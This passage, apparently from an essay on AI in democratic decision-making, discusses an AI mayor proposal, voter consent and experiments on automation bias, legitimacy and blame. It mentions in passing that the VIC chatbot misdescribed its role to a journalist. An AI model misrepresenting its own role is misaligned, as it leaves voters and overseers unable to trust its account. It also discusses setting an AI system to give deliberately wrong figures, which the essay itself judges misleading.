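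Defenders can fairly reply that politicians often invent their reasons afterwards, that a chatbot would at least answer every question politely, and that better instructions would let it correct mistakes. A well-designed system might respond to evidence more readily than a stubborn mayor. But politicians can lose their reputation or their office for giving a bad reason. VIC had neither to lose, and Miller could have said truthfully that the reason was not his.

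Collins raised a different objection. People believed a parking garage in Cheyenne was unsafe at night, and although the data did not support them, the city was installing emergency call boxes so that they would feel safe. He thought this showed the need for a human mayor. His objection is less convincing than the argument about reasons, because a program could take people's fears into account if someone included them in its input. The example does show that someone has to decide how much a fear should count when the facts don't support it, and residents may want to argue about that with the person who decides.

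### Equal control

Citizens have an equal say at an election, and afterwards they should have fair opportunities to influence and contest what their representatives do. Miller chose VIC's model, wrote its instructions and would have selected the documents it was given, although he claimed that he would have no special influence over it. His preference for scepticism about lofty proposals would have affected every plan for a new library or tram line, and no other resident had the chance to add an instruction.

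Ordinary politics is unequal as well. A mayor's friends and donors get more of her time than other people do. But opponents can expose a donation and ask voters to punish the mayor for it. They may not know which sentence in a chatbot's instructions changed a decision. Publishing the instructions would make this easier to work out, but it would not help residents understand the effects of the supplier's training, which Miller himself could not have explained in detail.

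Gaitana meets this objection better than VIC because it gives every member one vote, but it assumes that the members have a single will. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that a people's collective will is indeterminate, and gives an example with seven voters. Four prefer option A to B and B to C. Two prefer B, then C, then A, and one prefers C, then B, then A. Two reasonable voting rules produce different winners from these same preferences. A wins if only first choices count. B wins by nine points to eight if a first choice earns two points and a second choice one.

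A yes-or-no vote on a single bill avoids this paradox only because someone has already chosen the bill. Revel and Pénigaud add that what people say they want depends on which options they see and whether they answer in public or in secret. They recommend using AI to help citizens find common ground and understand their disagreements, but warn against making its output binding. They say such a system should work like a compass, which helps a group choose a route without prescribing one.

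Their argument also draws on political theorists who value the separation between citizens and their representatives. As long as a representative is visibly separate from the voters, they can say that she has misunderstood what they want. If a program's output counts as what the people want, a member who objects to it seems to be opposing the people, even if 49% of them agree with her.

Parliaments also reduce complicated opinions to yes or no, and elections also depend on counting rules, so indeterminacy alone is not a reason to reject Gaitana. A stronger objection is that parliament debates and amends a bill before it votes, so a count of members' opinions can be out of date by the final vote. Suppose that Gaitana's members reject a fishing bill by 310 to 290 because it has no exemption for small boats, and an amendment adds one an hour before the final vote. A human representative can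 see that the amendment meets the main objection. One who must follow the count has to vote against a bill that most of the members might now support, or wait for a new consultation, though Congress will not delay the vote for it.

### Whether voters' consent answers the objections

Voters' consent answers some of these objections. Nobody could have accused Miller of deceiving the public, whereas Rosário's colleagues could reasonably have accused Rosário of it. Voters would also have known whom to remove if VIC governed badly. Albanians had no comparable choice over their AI "minister", because they voted in May 2025 and Rama did not present it as a member of his cabinet until September.

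But only some of the people who have to live with the decisions have consented. Collins received 57% of the votes in the Cheyenne primary. If Miller had won the mayor's office by that margin, VIC would also have governed the other 43%, along with children and everyone who had not voted. Any mayor governs people who did not vote for them, but the losing side normally accepts the result because it can still argue with the winner, who may listen. Miller's supporters could give up their own claim to a mayor who considers their arguments, but not their neighbours' claim.

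Pitkin's criticism of theories that define representation as authorisation applies here. If representing people means only that they gave someone authority at the start, whatever that person does afterwards counts as representation, however badly it serves them. Winning the November 2024 election would have authorised Miller to take office, but it could not have shown that VIC's decision on a swimming pool two years later was a good one, or supplied the missing explanation.

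It is also unclear what Cheyenne's voters would have consented to. They could not know which model would be in use in 2027, and the chatbot had already misdescribed its role to a journalist. A promise to follow the party leadership is vague too, but a party has a record, a programme and members who can change its policy.

Gaitana's voters would have known more than VIC's about what they were getting. Many people think a representative should simply do what constituents want. A candidate who promises this offers a familiar kind of representation with a new way of collecting instructions. Consent is therefore a better defence of Gaitana than of VIC, but it does not cover Indigenous voters who supported someone else and could not use the platform, or members whose conditional answers the program turned into a plain yes.

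A candidate who wins on such a pledge remains free to break it. Where a constitution guarantees members a free mandate, no one can enforce the pledge, and *Bromley v GLC* would stop an English councillor from treating it as binding. Voters who chose an AI system because they distrust politicians would have to trust a politician to obey it. Miller admitted to Wolfson that a vote for VIC was legally a vote for Miller himself.

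A candidate could offer most of the benefits by promising only to consult the system on every decision, publish the request and the reply before the vote, and explain every vote in public, whether or not it followed the recommendation. Residents could then see what the program had recommended and try to change the representative's mind. If representatives had to explain only the votes that departed from the recommendation, they could most easily avoid giving reasons by agreeing with the program every time.

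## Experiments on deference, legitimacy and blame

Experiments can isolate the effect of using AI in a way that Victor Miller's defeat in Cheyenne cannot. Researchers can give two groups the same decision and change only whether a person or a program made it. These experiments test whether people follow algorithms too readily, whether citizens accept the resulting decisions, and whom they blame when a decision goes wrong. Most participants were officials or members of the public, not elected politicians.

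### Whether people follow algorithms too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong. Suppose a program reports that a school has only 180 pupils and recommends closing it, but a councillor also has the attendance register, which lists 280. If she trusts the program over the register and votes to close the school, she shows automation bias.

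Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits one's prior views. A councillor who has wanted to close a school for years might ignore its enrolment register when a program recommends closing it, but demand a recount of pupils if the program named a school he liked. He is using the recommendation to support a decision he had already made rather than trusting the program too much, so warning him about computer errors would probably not help.

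In the first of a set of Dutch experiments from the early 2020s, 605 people received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the experiment showed no automation bias.

The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether a person or a program had made the prediction.

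A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

Comparing an algorithm with a human expert shows whether people trust the algorithm more than the expert, but not whether they trust either the right amount. For example, a council that copies its consultants' mistakes as readily as an algorithm's would show no automation bias in this comparison.

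Dutch police officers were also selective. *'Just like I thought'*, titled after their typical reaction, describes an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system.

Researchers varied whether a program's recommendation agreed with an officer's own intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This tendency can limit the harm when the program is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means that a fair program may fail to correct unfair officers.

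Some people defer to algorithms too little. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) uses the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring human forecasters or decision-makers to algorithms that generally perform better. It identifies a desire for agency as one cause. That desire is presumably strong in people who stood for election in order to make decisions.

A language model may have more influence than a single score because people can question and argue with it. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Americans divided a public budget among four government bodies, chosen because liberals and conservatives tend to disagree about funding them. They then discussed their choices with a chatbot for three to 20 exchanges and divided the money again. Some of the chatbots had a liberal or conservative bias. Participants moved towards a biased chatbot's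 position whatever their own party, which selective adherence alone would not predict.

This task is closer to a councillor's work than rating a teacher is. But participants had to consult the chatbot, had no colleagues to talk to and did not have to defend the budget afterwards.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how far people move towards advice. Its 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice and then made a final forecast. The advice came from a human expert, an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant, or a combination of these. When both AI systems gave advice, participants' first forecasts carried about a third of the weight in their final forecasts.

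Suppose the correct figure is 100, a participant first forecasts 90, and the personal assistant wrongly recommends 130. The organisation could set its own system to recommend 70, so that the two recommendations average 100. The experiment tried a correction of this kind, which reduced the average error but did not eliminate it, partly because people do not discard their first forecast. If the participant gives all three numbers equal weight, the result is about 97.

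If council staff who know that members consult chatbots privately tried the same thing, they would be giving members a figure they knew to be wrong, and would mislead any member who relied on it alone. It would be more honest to give members the correct figure and explain why a chatbot might give a different one.

### What may be different for elected members

Research on politicians and AI often does not examine how they respond to its advice. For example, in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 about AI's future effects and regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* focuses on government officials, partly because transparency rules make information about them easier to obtain.

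Elected members could be either more or less deferential than these officials. A councillor who votes in public and wants to be re-elected has a reason to look for mistakes that opponents might find later. But if the program's score is on the public record, following it may look safer than overruling it. Under party discipline, a member may also accept or ignore a recommendation because the party leadership has already decided.

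*Big voter is watching you* (Evidence & Policy Blog, 2024) describes a survey of members of Swiss cantonal parliaments, which suggests that voters' scrutiny affects how members respond to experts. Members who felt closely watched were warier of experts who might have a hidden agenda, such as those representing large corporations. They were also more receptive to experts who called for specific policy action.

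These results have conflicting implications for AI. Members who feel closely watched might distrust a system because a company sells it, but they might also find a definite list of schools to close more persuasive than a general analysis. However, the survey was about human experts in the news, and these members may differ from their colleagues in other ways too.

### Whether citizens accept the decisions

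Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested how the use of an algorithm affects the perceived legitimacy of the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German-language volunteer panel read a text of about 250 words and saw the same chart of the budget. The last paragraph of the text described one of three ways of making the decision: EU politicians decided alone, an algorithm decided alone, or an algorithm suggested a budget that the politicians then passed.

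Participants answered on five-point scales. The table shows how the two arrangements with an algorithm compared with politicians alone.

| What participants judged | Algorithm alone | Algorithm suggests, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part and have influence | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |
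| Whether the budget would achieve its goals | 0.22 lower | No significant difference |
| Whether they accepted and agreed with the decision | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |

The largest effect was on citizens' influence when the algorithm decided alone. Its correlation was 0.25, so the arrangement explained about 6% of the variation in answers. The other significant differences in the table had correlations between 0.11 and 0.15. These effects are modest, but they came from changing one paragraph about an identical budget.

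The mixed arrangement did about as well as politicians alone on three of the four measures. Only 182 people judged politicians alone and 186 judged the mixed arrangement, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Participants thought the mixed arrangement gave citizens less influence, although elected politicians still had to approve the budget.

Participants rated the automation of the mixed arrangement at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the algorithm alone and 2.1 for politicians alone. Participants were not told how carefully the politicians considered the algorithm's suggestion, and they might have judged the process more harshly if they had learned that the politicians approved it without reading it.

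Even decisions made by politicians alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' influence. The EU is distant for most people, so they had little sense of participation for an algorithm to reduce. The reduction may be larger for a town council whose members hold surgeries and answer questions at public meetings.

Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024), in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*, ran three studies with UK respondents, who also preferred AI to advise politicians, citizens and human experts instead of deciding by itself. They wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than any of these groups. They accepted it more readily for decisions with little ideological content. School closures are unlikely to be among these, although planning the bus routes afterwards may be.

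More recent surveys show that support for even an advisory role can be limited. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, analysed answers collected in November 2024 from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. On a scale from 1 (no support) to 5 (complete support), support for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions averaged 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. Support for AI or robots that decide for politicians averaged 1.40 and 2.21. Almost half of British respondents chose the lowest score for the first idea, and nearly four in five did so for the second.

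The survey results seem less favourable to AI advice than those of the German experiment, but the German participants judged a particular budget process, while the British and Japanese respondents gave their opinion of a general idea. The survey respondents also did not rate members of parliament who work without AI, so the score of 2.12 does not show that people would consider an AI-assisted decision worse than an ordinary one.

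The survey also casts doubt on the appeal that Miller and Edi Rama made to people who distrust politicians. In the UK, trust in government had no significant association with support for letting AI decide. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to let AI replace politicians' decisions. Support was more closely associated with opinions of AI itself. Among British respondents, each extra point on a seven-point scale for seeing AI as beneficial went with 0.23 points more support for AI that helps members of parliament, after accounting for age, education, ideology and other factors.

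The type of decision matters in administration as well. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, found people in both countries fairly open to AI for routine tasks but less so for complex or discretionary decisions. Horvath, James and colleagues, in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked British participants about systems that process permit applications. According to Pickering and colleagues' summary, support was higher for accurate, transparent systems with an accessible appeal, and lower where private companies were involved. A council can be just as transparent, but residents usually cannot appeal against a policy it adopts.

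Familiarity with algorithms may not make people more accepting of them. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers a human or an algorithmic manager. The algorithm affected their job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later their views on AI in public policy had not changed. Factual information about the technology did change people's views. A council that hopes residents will get used to its algorithm may therefore do better to tell them how it works.

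Thinking about AI can also change people's standards for human decision-makers. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes research on how likely people thought they were to face discrimination from AI or from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, said that once AI becomes a conceivable alternative, people may question whether human decision-making is always best. If a councillor rejects a program's list, residents may now want a better explanation of the council's own choice.

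### Whether following an algorithm shifts blame

Critics of algorithms in government have long worried that officials will use them to avoid blame. Officials can blame the program if they follow bad advice, but have to explain themselves if they reject good advice. If both effects exist, following the program is safer for them, whatever they think of its advice.

In 2021, American researchers presented about 2,800 people with a story about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then causes another accident and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides without advice. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison, which the judge rejects. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

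| The judge's decision | 2021: blame compared with a judge who had no advice | 2022: the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm's bad advice to release the driver | Higher by 9% of the scale, or about 0.8 points | Slightly higher, but not significantly |
| Rejected the algorithm's good advice to imprison the driver | Higher by 6% of the scale, or about 0.5 points | Slightly higher, but not significantly |

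Participants put some blame on the algorithm, but following it did not reduce the judge's share. The effects were small and did not differ significantly by whether the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Rejecting good advice did not bring significantly more blame than following bad advice.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2022 with 1,423 people, partly to find out why agreeing with the algorithm affected how much people blamed a judge. Some participants thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgement, and they blamed the judge more. This view accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated effect of agreeing, although the statistical method depends on assumptions the researchers could not fully test.

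Attitudes to experts affected blame most when the judge rejected good advice. In that case, participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted them least. Many of the others seemed to think it was reasonable to ignore an expert, even though the expert had been right. Voters may therefore react very differently from one another when a councillor overrules a program.

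Decision-makers may still expect an algorithm to protect them from blame. An analysis of real bail decisions in Kentucky, where voters elect the judges, found that a program's lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. The analyst attributed this to judges expecting less blame for a released defendant's crime if they had followed the recommendation. The judges may also have found the advice useful. But if they deferred to avoid blame, the experiments suggest that the public does not accept that excuse.

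Unlike a judge, a council spreads blame for a decision across many members, and some procedures, such as automatic budget cuts, help them avoid a clear vote. It is also harder to see whether the advice a council received was good. If a council rejects a program's list of schools to close and closes others, nobody can observe what would have happened under the list, so the council may never be blamed for rejecting good advice, whereas the victims are visible when it follows the list and a closure goes badly.

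The blame experiments also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The newer surveys of parliamentary AI measure what people support but not whom they blame. Voters who use language models every day might be more forgiving of a councillor who trusted one, or less forgiving because they know that these models make things up.

### From imagined decisions to recorded votes

Imagined scenarios are useful for isolating a cause. Everyone in the German experiment saw the same budget, so apart from chance, the differences in their answers must have come from the description of how it was made. A real budget could not provide this comparison, because a council can adopt it in only one way.

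The scenarios are much weaker evidence of how large an effect would be at an election. The story about the judge did not change how likely participants were to vote for the judge, even in the 2021 samples that showed a small rise in blame. Real voters also hear from opponents, journalists and parties. A rival who spent a month attacking a councillor for deferring to a chatbot could make the issue matter far more than a short text does.

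Participants may also be more attentive than voters. The analysis of the 2022 blame experiment included only the 1,423 of 3,656 participants who passed an attention check. An electorate also includes people like those excluded, some of whom may never learn that a program was involved.

An experiment on deference that supplies contradictory evidence along with the recommendation also cannot measure how often a busy councillor would have asked for that evidence. The Dutch researchers gave it to participants, who only had to decide what to believe. Councillors often have to find it themselves, and in Tromsø the report's writers had not finished looking for it.

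A council could gather some of this evidence about itself. Before seeing a program's list of schools to close, each member could write down their own choices, as participants in the forecasting experiment did with their first estimates. The clerk could publish these choices after the vote. A member who switched to the program's list might have learned something from it, and could explain what. If nearly every member switched and few could explain why, residents would have better evidence of deference than the vote alone provides.
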